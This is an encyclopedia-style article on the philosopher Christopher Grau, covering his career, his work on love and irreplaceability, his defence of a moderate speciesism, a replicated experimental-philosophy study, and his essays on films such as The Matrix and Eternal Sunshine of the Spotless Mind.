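# Christopher Grau: career and work on love, film and machine ethics

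## Who is Christopher Grau, and where has he studied and taught?

Christopher Grau is an American philosopher who writes on ethics, love, personal identity and film. He taught at Clemson University in South Carolina from 2007 to 2022 and is now Associate Professor Emeritus there. Readers who follow artificial intelligence are most likely to know him from his essay *There Is No "I" in "Robot"* (2011), a chapter in Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson's edited collection *Machine Ethics* (Cambridge University Press). In it, Grau uses the 2004 film *I, Robot* to ask whether people should build robots that act on utilitarian principles.

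In his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), Grau lists twenty-one journal articles and book chapters. Only two concern robots: the 2011 chapter and the shorter 2006 version that he expanded into it. Most of the others are about films, love, or the moral standing of human beings and animals. He has also edited or co-edited four books. In the robot essay, he draws a good deal on this other work, and also on both philosophers who supervised his theses.

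### Education

Grau studied philosophy at New York University from 1988 to 1992, graduating with a BA and departmental honors. His honors thesis, "Self-interest, Morality, and Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*", was about a 1986 book in which the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from rational self-interest. Gauthier argued that people who care only about their own advantage would still agree to limit how they pursue it, because each of them does better under such an agreement than without one. Grau's thesis supervisor was Frances Kamm, who is known for her close analysis of hypothetical cases, many of them about when someone may harm a few people to save a larger number.

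In 1993 he moved to Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, where he earned an MA and then a doctorate. Susan Wolf supervised his dissertation, "The Irreplaceability of Persons", and J. B. Schneewind, a historian of moral philosophy, was the second reader. In it, Grau defends the ordinary reluctance to exchange a loved one for someone with the same or better qualities.

Sources give different dates for Grau's dissertation, *The Irreplaceability of Persons*. The online index PhilPapers lists it under 2003, but according to his CV, Grau finished at Johns Hopkins in 2002, and his paper *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* cites the dissertation as a 2002 work. Grau's date is preferable. The later year may be when a dissertation database added the dissertation.

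Wolf is best known for "Moral Saints", an essay arguing that people need not aspire to a life wholly devoted to morality. She has also written on free will, the subject of Grau's earliest work. He was a teaching assistant for her course on free will and moral responsibility, and in 1996 he shared a departmental essay prize for "Mechanism, Ability, and Responsibility". His first publication, "Moral Responsibility and Wolf's Ability" (2000), came out of a talk he gave in Utrecht two years earlier and is about his supervisor's theory. He has published nothing else mainly about free will, but his interest in agency continued in his dissertation, where one chapter draws on Kant's ideas about agency.

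As a graduate student, Grau also held two fellowships that relate to his later work. The first, in the autumn of 1999, was for a seminar in Florence called "Defining Humanity". The second was a teaching fellowship at Johns Hopkins in 2000, where he taught his own course, "The Concept of a Person". He was also interested in film before he finished his doctorate, and gave a talk on philosophy and *The Matrix* at Loyola College in Baltimore in April 2001.

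### Teaching posts

While a graduate student, Grau taught ethics and logic at Villa Julie College and an introductory course at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. In 2002 he was a visiting instructor at Dartmouth College, where he taught medical ethics and shared an introductory course with the philosopher Julia Driver. The following academic year he was a lecturer at Brooklyn College.

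His first assistant professorship was at Florida International University in Miami, from 2003 to 2006. In his last year there, he was also associate chair for the university's Biscayne Bay campus. He taught two film courses at the university, along with ethics, critical thinking and a graduate course on theories of human nature.

He then went to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill for 2006–2007 as a visiting assistant professor and a fellow of its Parr Center for Ethics. Wolf had by then moved to Chapel Hill, and she and Grau organized a working group on philosophy, film and fiction with money from the Mellon Foundation. Grau presented an early version of his essay on the film *Solaris* to the group in June 2007. The essay later appeared in a book that he and Wolf edited, subtitled *Philosophy, Film, and Fiction*.

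Clemson hired him as an assistant professor in 2007 and promoted him to associate professor in 2011. That year he also became the first faculty member in residence at Holmes Hall, which housed students of the university's honors college. He was associate chair of the Department of Philosophy and Religion from 2012 to 2015. He taught introductory philosophy and courses closely related to his research, on the philosophy of film, the philosophy of art, and friendship and love. With his colleague Todd May, he also led an undergraduate project on the moral status of animals, a subject he had already taught at Chapel Hill. He left the regular faculty at the end of 2022 and became emeritus in 2023.

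The CV dates from May 2024, and little in the public record has changed since. In July 2026 Clemson University's *Christopher M. Grau* page still listed him as Associate Professor Emeritus. In June 2026 the newest publications listed on PhilPeople, a directory where philosophers keep their own profiles, were *The Oxford Handbook of the Philosophy of Love* (2024), which he edited with Aaron Smuts, and their introduction to it. He has also posted a talk, *Love, Reason, and Irreplaceability (Draft)*, which he gave at Bates College in 2017 and in the Czech Republic in 2018. He had planned to revise it for the handbook but decided not to, and put it online because he thought it might still be useful.

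### Professional service and research interests

Grau's longest commitment outside his own university was to the Society for the Philosophic Study of the Contemporary Visual Arts (SPSCVA), where he served from 2008 to 2022, first as secretary and then as vice president. According to SPSCVA's *About the Society*, philosophers who had trouble finding places to publish or present work on film founded the society in 1989. It publishes the journal *Film and Philosophy* and holds sessions at the regional meetings of the American Philosophical Association, the main professional body for philosophers in the United States.

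He also coordinated its program at the association's Eastern Division meetings, collecting and choosing the papers. For the meetings in December 2014 (ISPR Presence News, *Call*, 2014) and January 2017 (PhilEvents, *CFP*), authors were to send him complete papers of 20 to 25 minutes on film, photography, video or other visual media. From 2011 to 2013 he edited the philosophy of film category on PhilPapers.

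Grau reviewed submissions for *Mind*, *Utilitas* and the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism*, as well as several journals on computing and technology, including *Minds and Machines* and *Ethics and Information Technology*. He also sat on the American Philosophical Association's Committee on Philosophy and Computers from 2004 to 2007, when he wrote the first versions of his essay on robots.

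On his PhilPeople profile, Grau divides his published work into three strands: how films bear on ethics, why people treat someone or something as irreplaceable, and objections to moral theory that draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein. The objections need some explanation, because Wittgenstein himself wrote very little about ethics.

A moral theory in this sense derives verdicts about particular cases from one or a few general principles. Utilitarianism is the standard example. Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein tend to doubt that ethics works like this. They look at how concepts such as "person" or "human being" function in people's lives, and they argue that replacing such a concept with a checklist of capacities, such as reasoning or self-awareness, loses much of what gave it moral weight. Grau used an argument of this kind in one chapter of his dissertation, where he stressed how basic the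 concept of a person is to people's lives and beliefs.

Grau's PhilPeople profile lists his three specialties as "Value Theory", "Anti-Theory" and "Values in Film". His CV instead lists value theory, personal identity, and philosophy and film, with Wittgenstein as an area of competence, so the label "anti-theorist" fits him only loosely. In a 2009 study of *Beyond Moral Judgment*, by the philosopher Alice Crary, he supports her aim of defending the broad conception of moral thought found in Iris Murdoch and Cora Diamond. But he doubts that her account can deal satisfactorily with moral disagreement or with the kind of objectivity she wants for ethics, and he suggests ways to repair it. In a 2015 paper, he looks for common ground with Jeff McMahan, a prominent critic of Wittgenstein-inspired arguments about the moral importance of being human, by arguing that McMahan's framework has more room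 for the intuitions behind those arguments than McMahan allows.

### Four ideas used in his work

Two things are qualitatively identical when they exactly resemble each other, and numerically identical when "they" are really one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* describes this distinction as time-honored. A perfect copy of the *Mona Lisa* would be qualitatively identical to the original but numerically distinct from it, since there would be two paintings. A thing can also change its qualities and remain numerically the same, like a poker that is hot in the evening and cold in the morning. When philosophers discuss personal identity, they are usually asking what makes someone numerically the same person over time, however much he or she has changed.

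A being has **moral status** if its treatment matters morally for its own sake. Smashing a neighbor's toaster wrongs only the neighbor, but torturing the neighbor's dog also wrongs the dog. Philosophers disagree about which features give a being moral status. In a draft of *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, Grau (2009) summarizes the two main traditions by saying that utilitarians emphasize sentience, the capacity to have sensations and feelings, while followers of Kant emphasize autonomy, which for Kant involves free will and moral responsibility.

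Moral status can also come in degrees. Grau places most animals between objects that feel nothing and human beings. He explains this middle position with a distinction from Kamm, his former teacher, that a creature may have moral status without being the kind of creature that can have claims against us. Its pain is then a reason not to hurt it, but it has no right that would rule out hurting it for a large enough benefit to others.

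Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest net happiness for everyone affected. In the traditional version, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, happiness means pleasure and the absence of pain. In principle, one adds up the happiness each available act would bring to everybody, subtracts the suffering, and picks the act with the highest total.

Grau illustrates the problem this causes with a standard case. A doctor could kill one healthy but lonely and unhappy person and use the organs to save five others. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the one has 10 units of happiness ahead and each of the five has 20. Killing the one yields 100 units and sparing him yields 10, so the theory favors the killing if there are no other effects to count. Most people think killing him would be gravely wrong.

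A utilitarian can reply that real doctors should never reason this way, because patients would stop trusting hospitals. This reply depends on distinguishing utilitarianism as a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, from utilitarianism as a decision procedure, which people follow when they choose. Someone can accept the criterion while advising against the procedure. The reply gives doctors a reason to follow a rule against killing patients, but by the utilitarian criterion, the killing could still be right if nobody would ever find out.

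**Machine ethics** is the study of whether and how machines can be made to act ethically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* places it under ethics for AI systems themselves, as opposed to ethical questions about AI as a tool that people make and use. If a hospital uses a program to assign beds, whether the program leaks patients' records is a question about a tool, while how it should choose between two patients when only one bed is free is a question in machine ethics. Most of Grau's robot essay is about machine ethics, though he also considers what people would owe to a robot that could feel, which depends on the robot's moral status.

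## What does Grau say about love, persons and animals?

In his dissertation, *The Irreplaceability of Persons*, Grau defends people's reluctance to exchange a loved one for someone else with the same qualities. The reluctance is puzzling because people usually love someone partly for qualities such as wit or kindness, which others may also have. Some philosophers consider it irrational, but Grau argues that it fits with how people value persons in general, animals and some objects. He later published two papers on the puzzle. "Irreplaceability and Unique Value" is mostly about what kind of value is involved, and "Love and History" is about whether the attachment needs a justification.

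### Missy and the swap

Grau opens the first paper with a real $2.3 million project to clone a pet dog named Missy. The owners knew that the clone would not be Missy, but they hoped to go on loving in the new dog what they had loved in the old one. Some critics called the owners too sentimental, but Grau thinks they were not sentimental enough. He imagines Missy pointing out that the family seemed to love her throughout her life, even though her coat and temperament changed a good deal. She asks why they are so ready to transfer that love to another dog that happens to have her present qualities, and she objects to being replaced the way people replace a broken toaster oven.

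The owners' attitude has a long philosophical history. In Plato's *Symposium*, the priestess Diotima teaches that people love only what is good. A lover begins with one beautiful body, notices that other bodies are beautiful too, moves on to beautiful souls and then to the sciences, and finally loves the idea of the good itself. Anyone equally good and beautiful could replace the person the lover started with. Blaise Pascal similarly concluded that people only ever love qualities. If a man loves a woman for her beauty, he will stop loving her if smallpox destroys it but does not kill her, so he did not love her. The same goes for qualities of mind, which a person can also lose. But nobody could love a bare self with no qualities.

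Grau answers with a thought experiment. A friend you love is moving to another planet exactly like Earth, where she will pursue the same plans as successfully as she would have here. You will never have contact with her again. Just before she leaves, someone makes an exact physical and psychological duplicate of her, who takes over her job and other responsibilities. Your friend is no worse off, but most people would still feel that they had lost something. Similarly, if you were the one leaving and your friend didn't mind getting your duplicate instead, you would probably feel insulted.

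Since the duplicate has all the friend's qualities, a love of qualities cannot explain the sense of loss. The case counts only against Pascal's view of what people in fact love. It doesn't show that the feeling is justified, and Grau doesn't claim that it does. The feeling also doesn't depend on believing that the friend is one of a kind, because someone can accept that duplicates are possible and value her just as before.

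Grau rejects the choice that Pascal's argument seems to leave between loving a set of qualities and loving something featureless behind them. He takes his reason from Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*. A table is wooden and brown, but it is neither a bundle of these properties nor a mysterious object hidden behind them. A person has qualities in the same way. Grau also uses the distinction between types and tokens. The word "banana" contains one type of vowel, the letter *a*, and three tokens of it. To love someone as irreplaceable is to value a token, this particular person, and a duplicate is a different token of the same type.

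This explains what people love, but not why it is reasonable to love it. Reasons are general, so if a man says he loves his wife for her sense of humor, the same reason applies to her duplicate. Grau sets this problem aside until "Love and History".

### Unique value

Grau uses the term **unique value** for the value people give to something they treat as irreplaceable. It can't be a kind of intrinsic value, though the two are easy to confuse. According to the philosopher G. E. Moore, a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what the thing is like in itself, so two exact duplicates must have the same amount. But someone who refuses to accept a duplicate as a replacement values the two differently.

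Grau relies on Christine Korsgaard's point that philosophers often treat two separate questions as one. One is whether a thing's value comes from the thing itself or from its relations to other things. The other is whether people value it as a means or as an end. A child's crude drawing may have little value in itself, but a parent can still treasure it as an end because of who drew it. Grau calls the value something has as an end its "final value", and concludes that unique value is a final value that rests on relational properties, such as a thing's history.

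But not everything with that sort of value is irreplaceable, as Grau shows with Jimi Hendrix's guitars. Suppose a collector wants a guitar that Hendrix played, and values it for its own sake. A new copy won't do, because Hendrix never played it, but any other guitar he played would do just as well. A second collector wants only the guitar Hendrix played at Woodstock, and would accept no substitute, assuming he played just one there. Both collectors would turn down a new copy, so the swap test alone can't distinguish the two cases. The Woodstock guitar is irreplaceable because no other guitar shares the relevant part of its history.

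| What someone values | Source of the value | Acceptable substitute |
|---|---|---|
| A dollar bill, as a means | Its relations to other things | Any other dollar bill |
| An ornate frying pan, as an end | The pan's own features | A similarly ornate pan |
| Any guitar Hendrix played, as an end | Its history | Another guitar he played |
| The guitar Hendrix played at Woodstock, as an end | A history no other guitar shares | None |

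Lovers have a history with each other that nobody else shares. A duplicate of your partner made this morning would have no past with you, even if it seemed to remember one. Grau puts particular weight on what the two people have done together as responsible agents. The philosopher Christopher Gowans thought that agency alone could explain irreplaceability. Grau disagrees, because a mother can love a newborn who isn't yet capable of responsible action, and because people also treat some animals and objects as irreplaceable.

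### Parfit's replica

Derek Parfit thought that people should accept the swap. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined falling in love with Mary Smith, who then uses a machine to make a replica of herself. Parfit claimed that he would love the replica, and ought to, because she has a body exactly like Mary's and is psychologically continuous with her. He agreed that a shared history matters in love, which is why Mary's identical twin couldn't simply take her place. But he thought it was enough that the replica has perfect copies of Mary's memories.

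In *Love and History* (2010), Grau replies that this view treats the past as valuable only for its effects. On this view, shared memories matter because they help two people get along now and in the future, and a replica with copied memories would get along with you equally well. Grau thinks that love is often also a commitment to someone with a particular origin and past. Parfit's strongest argument against the importance of identity involves one person dividing into two. Grau notes that both resulting people really have the original's past, so the case has less bearing on whether history matters in love.

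Grau takes his model of backward-looking love from Robert Kraut, who compared love to the way proper names work. On the older "descriptivist" view, a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker associates with it. Kripke objected that people often refer to someone they are badly misinformed about. If all you believe about Chubby Checker is that he wrote "The Twist", you are wrong, but you are still talking about Chubby Checker. The name has a historical connection to him and wouldn't transfer to someone exactly like him. Kraut thought that love, too, could begin with a person's qualities and then become attached to the individual.

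Amelie Rorty criticized Kraut's comparison. She thought such "rigid" love would be blind to change, and that when people want to be loved for themselves, they really want the love to last. Grau responds to the first point by quoting Kraut's own statement that every love has its limits. He responds to the second by imagining that he is terminally ill and falls in love with a month to live. He would know the relationship couldn't last, but could still care whether his lover loved him or only his blue eyes and his skill at croquet.

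Grau argues that backward-looking love is nonrational but not irrational, because it is too basic to need a justification. He draws on Mark Johnston, who pointed out that people who demand a justification for a concern usually want to hear how it makes the world go better. But nothing more basic justifies the concern that the world go better. Self-concern is similar. "Because I am I" is hardly a reason for wanting to survive yourself, and not just wanting someone exactly like you to survive, but few people would call the wish irrational. Grau accepts that consciousness, agency and a shared past help explain why people form these attachments, but he doubts that any list of reasons could fully justify loving one particular person.

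This is a good answer to someone who simply demands a reason. It is less effective against Parfit, who argued from a theory of what persons are that identity matters less than people think. Grau says his remarks are not a comprehensive defense against such skeptics.

In *Irreplaceability and the Desire-Account of Love*, Nora Kreft (2022) imagines parents who are offered the chance to exchange their small child, Ada, for Eva, who has all the qualities they value in Ada and also sleeps better. Ada would be happy in her new family. If the parents accepted in a moment of confusion and then came to their senses, Kreft thinks they would feel grief and also guilt, as if they had wronged Ada merely by treating her as replaceable. A theory of love should explain the guilt as well as the grief.

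Kreft's targets include theories that base love on the relationship between two people. One of her objections is that if parents valued their relationship with a child as an instance of a valuable type, an equally good relationship with another child would make up for its loss, which it doesn't. Kreft mentions Grau only in a list of philosophers who have discussed irreplaceability, and this objection largely doesn't apply to him, since he thinks that people value the individual and not the type. The point about guilt is harder for him to answer. He notes that a friend who didn't mind the swap would insult you, but a unique shared history doesn't by itself explain why accepting a substitute would wrong anyone. Kreft proposes that love is a desire for open-ended "deep conversation" with another person, which can include looking at a beetle in the grass together. This account ties love to the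 moral importance of persons, but it isn't meant to explain why someone would treasure a guitar.

### An experiment on names and loved ones

If love works like naming, people's views about the two might be correlated. Grau and Cynthia Pury, a psychologist at Clemson, tested this in *Attitudes Towards Reference and Replaceability* (2013), analyzing online questionnaires from 162 people. The participants first read a story about John, who knows nothing about the mathematician Gödel except that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In the story, Schmidt did the work and Gödel took the credit. Participants were asked whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the man who really proved the theorem or the man who claimed the credit. The 66 who chose the real discoverer were classed as descriptivists, and the 96 who chose the impostor as Kripkeans.

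All of them then imagined exact duplicates replacing some shoes, a pet, a loved one, and an acquaintance such as a waiter. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how likely they would be to feel the same way about the duplicate, and how appropriate that would be. For a loved one, the Kripkeans averaged 2.4 for likelihood and 2.5 for appropriateness, while the descriptivists averaged 3.1 and 3.3. These differences were statistically significant but small, accounting for 3% and 4% of the variation in the ratings. Grau and Pury found similar differences for pets, but no significant ones for acquaintances or shoes. Even the descriptivists' averages for a loved one were below the midpoint of the scale, so they too tended to think it unlikely and inappropriate that they would feel the same way about the duplicate.

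Grau and Pury suggested that Kripkeans may care more about the past in general. They predicted that Kripkeans would be less inclined toward utilitarianism, because utilitarians care only about the future, but they didn't test that prediction.

The result failed to replicate. Florian Cova and colleagues organized repeats of 40 studies in experimental philosophy, and two researchers in Lithuania repeated this one with 387 people. Machery, Grau and Pury (2020) report in *Love and Power* that the Kripkeans again gave lower ratings for appropriateness, but the gap was only 0.196 standard deviations, about half the original size, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.092).

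Philosophers argued about what this meant in the comments on *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Jonathan Phillips pointed out that the repeat had more than a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Edouard Machery replied that first studies tend to overestimate effects, so the true effect was probably smaller and much easier to miss. Phillips came to accept that the repeat could have missed a small effect. Machery and colleagues later estimated that the repeat had only a 40% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

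They also combined the original data with the Lithuanian data and found a significant gap of 0.254 standard deviations. They then ran a new study with 715 people in the United States. For a loved one, the Kripkeans averaged 2.5 for likelihood and 2.6 for appropriateness, while the descriptivists averaged 2.9 and 3.0. Both gaps were significant, at 0.26 and 0.20 standard deviations, but the difference for pets was not significant. Across all three studies, the combined estimate of the gap for loved ones was 0.234 standard deviations.

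So there is probably a link, but it is weak. Two of the three authors were defending their own earlier result, and they preregistered the study's materials but not the sample size or the rules for excluding participants. On the Gödel question, about 74% of the Lithuanians gave the descriptivist answer, compared with 41% in the original study and 35% in the new American one. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Justin Sytsma objected that the question is ambiguous, because some people answer from John's point of view and others from the narrator's. A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. The findings also can't settle the dispute with Parfit, who accepted that people naturally prefer the original but thought they were wrong to give this any weight.

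### The moral importance of being human

In his papers on moral status, Grau defends another attachment that critics consider arbitrary, the special concern people have for human beings. This is a form of **speciesism**, which gives moral weight to species membership. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, still calls the moral arguments for vegetarianism compelling and those against factory farming "utterly convincing". He claims only that being human can count morally, along with other things, and he allows that an animal's moral status could sometimes equal or exceed a human being's.

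His first paper on the subject is about S. Matthew Liao's attempt to show, without appealing to species, that virtually all human beings have rights. Liao proposed that a being has rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning that the genes underlying the capacity to act morally are active and working together. Infants have these genes, and so do most people with severe cognitive disabilities.

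Grau (2010), in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, objects to Liao's account with the case of Betsy, a child whose genetic damage means that she will never be a moral agent. Her doctors first tell her parents that the damage only blocks the development of moral agency and that the relevant genes are intact. Months later they discover that there was a mix-up and Betsy lacks one of those genes. On Liao's account she may therefore not have rights, though she feels and thinks just as she did before. Grau finds it absurd that her rights could depend on a single gene.

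He also argues that the account is too generous. On this account, a cabbage with the relevant genes properly integrated would have rights even if damage permanently prevented it from feeling or thinking, and its interests would outweigh those of a great ape without the genes. The same would be true of a lawnmower with equivalent but permanently damaged hardware and software. Grau thinks the genes matter only because they normally produce moral agency, so their value is instrumental. He suggests that Liao would do better to treat being human as sufficient for rights but not necessary, which leaves open whether animals, aliens or machines could qualify on other grounds.

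In *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, Liao (2012) replied that these objections do not undermine his account, and he criticized Grau's defense of speciesism. Grau had anticipated one possible response, that Liao offered only a sufficient condition, so Betsy might have rights for some other reason. He answered that Liao would have to identify that reason without making the genes redundant.

In the 2015 paper listed on PhilPeople, Grau tries to fit intuitions about deprivation into Jeff McMahan's framework. A child who will never learn to speak seems unfortunate in a way that a dog does not. On the "species-norm" account, which McMahan argues against, this is because speech is normal for humans.

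In the 2016 paper, Grau defends "The Human Prejudice", an essay by Bernard Williams. Williams starts from the idea that nothing is important from the point of view of the universe. He argues that human beings matter more to us, and that this is enough to explain our concern for them. Critics such as Peter Singer base moral status on properties like sentience or rationality instead. Williams asks why those properties matter. If they matter because they matter to us, the same is true of being human. If they are supposed to be better in some absolute sense, the critics need to explain what that means.

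Julian Savulescu objected that a racist could treat race as a basic reason in the same way. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work. Racists who try to justify themselves usually appeal to supposed differences, such as in intelligence, while concern for human beings doesn't rest on such a claim. This difference is real, but a racist who gave no further reason would be just as wrong, and Williams himself accepted that concern for humanity could still be a prejudice despite the difference.

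Savulescu also called species membership arbitrary, since it depends on genes or the ability to interbreed. He argued that if half the population turned out to be made of silicon, people wouldn't much mind. Grau agrees, but says that the ordinary concept of a human being is much older than genetics and would cover the silicon people too. This answers the objection, but if chemistry and descent don't decide who counts as human, Grau needs to say what does. Any answer that mentions how these people think and feel brings him closer to his opponents' view.

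Another dispute is about the impartial observer, an imaginary figure that some philosophers use to explain what makes moral judgments objective. Williams argued that anyone who took on all the world's suffering would want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu both replied that he had forgotten about happiness, which most utilitarians also count. Grau thinks this reply misses the point, because the world's pleasures would be little consolation to a sane person who felt all that suffering. A utilitarian could answer that the observer only has to weigh suffering and happiness, not feel them. But as Grau notes, Williams argued elsewhere that it isn't clear that a dispassionate observer would favor utilitarianism.

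Williams ended with a story about aliens who are wiser than us and conclude that the universe would be better without our prejudices, or without us. He thought that people could intelligibly resist out of loyalty to their species, much as they might defend their culture. Savulescu accepts that they may resist being killed, partly out of self-interest. Grau complains that Savulescu neglects the harder case, in which the aliens would painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Grau doesn't attempt to say when being human should count or how much, which he calls difficult tasks.

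### The Oxford Handbook

*The Oxford Handbook of the Philosophy of Love*, Grau's most recent large project on the subject, contains thirty-three essays. According to PhilPeople, some are about the nature and value of love and others are about philosophers such as Plato, Kierkegaard, Schopenhauer and Murdoch. Kreft contributed a chapter on love and autonomy.

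## How does Grau use films in philosophy?

Grau's first big project on film was a collection of essays for the official website of *The Matrix* (1999). In the film, a computer hacker called Neo discovers that his whole life has been an illusion. Intelligent machines have taken over the Earth and use people as batteries, keeping them docile in pods by feeding them a simulated world, the Matrix.

The launch page for the essays, Warner Bros.'s *Philosophy and The Matrix* (2002), gives the date as November 20, 2002, and announces essays by eight contributors. The original site is gone, and the page survives mainly in copies that other people posted. Better evidence for Grau's role comes from the Humanist Discussion Group's *16.510 new on WWW* (2003), a bulletin for scholars who use computers in the humanities, which listed "The Philosophy of the Matrix ed. Christopher Grau" in February 2003.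 That May, Salon's *The Matrix Way of Knowledge* (2003) called the essays high-quality and the most curious feature of the site.

Oxford University Press published the collection as *Philosophers Explore The Matrix* (2005). It has fourteen chapters, plus extracts from Plato, Descartes, Berkeley, Robert Nozick and Hilary Putnam. Apart from Grau, the contributors were:

| Subject | Contributors |
|---|---|
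| Reality and perception | Tim Mawson, David Chalmers, Colin McGinn, Andy Clark, John Partridge |
| Freedom, ethics and value | James Pryor, Hubert and Stephen Dreyfus, Iakovos Vasiliou, Julia Driver, Michael McKenna |
| Religion | Richard Hanley, Rachel Wagner and Frances Flannery-Dailey |
| Technology | Kevin Warwick, a robotics researcher |

Grau's own chapter, *Bad Dreams, Evil Demons, and the Experience Machine*, asks whether all our experience could be an illusion, and whether it would matter. Descartes noticed that a dream can feel just like waking life, so nothing in your present experience proves that you are awake. But even a dreamer might be right about arithmetic, so Descartes imagined a powerful demon bent on deceiving him about everything. In the modern version, scientists keep a brain in a vat and use a computer to feed it false signals. Putnam replied that a brain that had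 always lived this way couldn't be as badly mistaken as the story supposes. Its word "tree" would never have been connected to real trees, so the word would refer to something else, such as whatever in the computer produces the experience of a tree.

The second question comes up in the film when Cypher, a rebel who has escaped the Matrix, betrays his friends for a pleasant life back inside it. Nozick imagined a similar choice in 1974. His "experience machine" would give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank, believing they were real. Nozick thought most people would refuse because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they do. Grau argues that this aversion expresses some of our most basic values. He thinks these values are legitimate, even though a hedonist holds that only pleasant experience is valuable in itself.

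### Driver on artificial beings

Julia Driver, who had taught with Grau at Dartmouth in 2002, wrote the chapter most closely related to his later work on robots. In *Artificial Ethics*, she asks whether the programs in the Matrix have moral standing. Some of them, such as Neo's pursuer Agent Smith, look and act like people. The human characters want to destroy them and never discuss whether this would be wrong.

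Driver argues that human beings have moral standing because they are conscious and sentient, and that they have more of it than animals because they can reason. How a being came into existence doesn't matter, since a child conceived in a laboratory has the same standing as any other. Its material doesn't matter either, since you would still be a person if someone transferred your consciousness to a plastic body. A sentient and rational program would therefore have a right to live, and switching it off would be as wrong as killing a human being unless there were a justification, such as Neo's self-defense against Smith.

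Smith shows anger, fear and sadistic pleasure, which suggests that he is conscious. He could still be an automaton, but Driver points out that the same doubt arises about other people. We usually infer that they are conscious because they are built and behave much as we do. She thinks a program could be similar in the relevant way if its code did the same job as the physical states behind our own minds, though she admits that this is very controversial.

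Driver also suggests that humans might have "antiquarian value" as the originals, like the *Mona Lisa* compared with its copies, but she denies that this affects their moral standing. Her view is hard to reconcile with Grau's later defense of speciesism, since she gives a sentient, rational program exactly the same standing as a human being.

The rest of her chapter is about whether people can do wrong inside the Matrix. Suppose that wearing fur is immoral, and someone there buys a fur coat. If the simulation includes a virtual animal that really suffers, the buyer has helped cause that suffering. If the simulation includes only the coat, Driver thinks the buyer does nothing wrong, though the choice may still reveal a bad character. Followers of Kant would object that intention is what counts. She answers that people would then be guilty of wrongs they intend in dreams, which seems absurd.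 The comparison is weaker than it looks, because dreamers arguably don't choose what they do, while Driver says that people in the Matrix make voluntary choices.

### How the book was received

Allan Hazlett (2006), reviewing *Philosophers Explore The Matrix*, called it by far the best of several books on the film's philosophy. He thought it had come out about five years too late, since by then most new undergraduates hadn't seen the film. He found Driver's remarks cogent but brief, and thought the chapters by Hanley and Chalmers were the best.

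Chalmers argues that most of what people in the Matrix believe is true. On his account, their minds are outside physical space, their space is made of computation, and someone outside that space created it. A religious believer could accept all three claims and still have true beliefs about tables and trees. Hazlett objects that the machines intend to deceive. If a traveler draws you an animal he made up, the drawing misleads you, even if you have never seen any other animal. Experiences designed to imitate the world of 1999 may misrepresent reality in the same way.

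Nearly every contributor who discussed the question took Chalmers's side, and Hazlett regretted that nobody defended the usual view. He also wanted a chapter by a specialist in the theory of knowledge on how you could know that you aren't in a Matrix. He would have left out several chapters, including Warwick's, which argues against Nozick on the ground that rats and chimpanzees will keep pressing a button that stimulates their brains' pleasure centers.

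### Harm that nobody feels

Grau returned to the experience machine in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind and the Morality of Memory* (2006). In the 2004 film, a company called Lacuna erases people's memories of former lovers. Clementine has her memories of Joel erased, and when he finds out, he does the same with his memories of her. Mary, who works for the company, learns that she once had an affair with her boss, Dr. Mierzwiak, and then had her memories of it erased.

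A utilitarian should approve of the memory-erasing procedure whenever it increases happiness overall. In the film it often doesn't, because the staff are incompetent and the secret gets out. Grau asks whether anything would be wrong with the procedure if it worked perfectly. He calls it a reverse experience machine because it takes away true memories, while Nozick's machine supplies false experiences. In both cases people give up the truth to gain pleasure or avoid pain. If a critic asks why truth matters when it only makes people miserable, Grau replies, much as he does about love, that the critic can't say what justifies valuing pleasant experience either.

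Losing the truth could still be a drawback without being a harm. To show that people can be harmed without feeling it, Grau uses Thomas Nagel's example of a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back. The man never finds out, but most people would say something bad has happened to him. Grau adopts Steven Luper's distinction between harms that wound and harms that deprive. Joel, Clementine and Mary have deprived themselves of part of the truth about their own lives.

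Grau draws on Kant to identify a further harm to oneself. Kant thought that people must never treat themselves merely as a means, and people who erase a painful memory manipulate their own minds as if they were repairing an object. They may have grounds for complaint even though they agreed to the erasure, because the person who wakes up afterwards may disagree with that choice, as Mary does.

Grau also argues that erasing someone from memory can harm the person erased. He changes the story so that Joel moves abroad and never discovers what Clementine did, and he thinks she has still harmed him. Erasing Joel leaves her with a false picture of her own past, which burning old letters would not do. Grau compares it to taking a drug that makes all your memories of a former spouse false and unflattering. He concludes that we may have a moral obligation to remember people we have been close to,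 though not to remember them fondly. He supports this with Iris Murdoch's view that morality requires us to see other people as they really are.

It is easier to accept that Clementine does something wrong than that Joel is worse off for it. In the book on the film that Grau edited for Routledge's series Philosophers on Film (2009), Driver explains how he could be. As Grau summarizes her chapter in his *Introduction*, being forgotten harms you if you want the other person to remember you and this desire plays a real part in your life. This explains Joel's loss, but it implies that someone who didn't care about being remembered would lose nothing. On Grau's account, that person might still be harmed. In *Memory, Desire, and Value in Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2009), Driver says it would be much too radical to claim that people ought not to have memories erased, and that any harm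 to the other person simply has to be weighed against other considerations.

In a postscript, Grau discusses drugs that blunt the emotions attached to traumatic memories. He doesn't support banning them, and he rejects several of the reasons the President's Council on Bioethics gave for warning against them. For example, the council worried that such drugs change a person's identity, but Grau replies that many harmless activities do that too. He thinks that for people with severe trauma, relief can outweigh the duty to remember, and that it would be cruel to refuse it.

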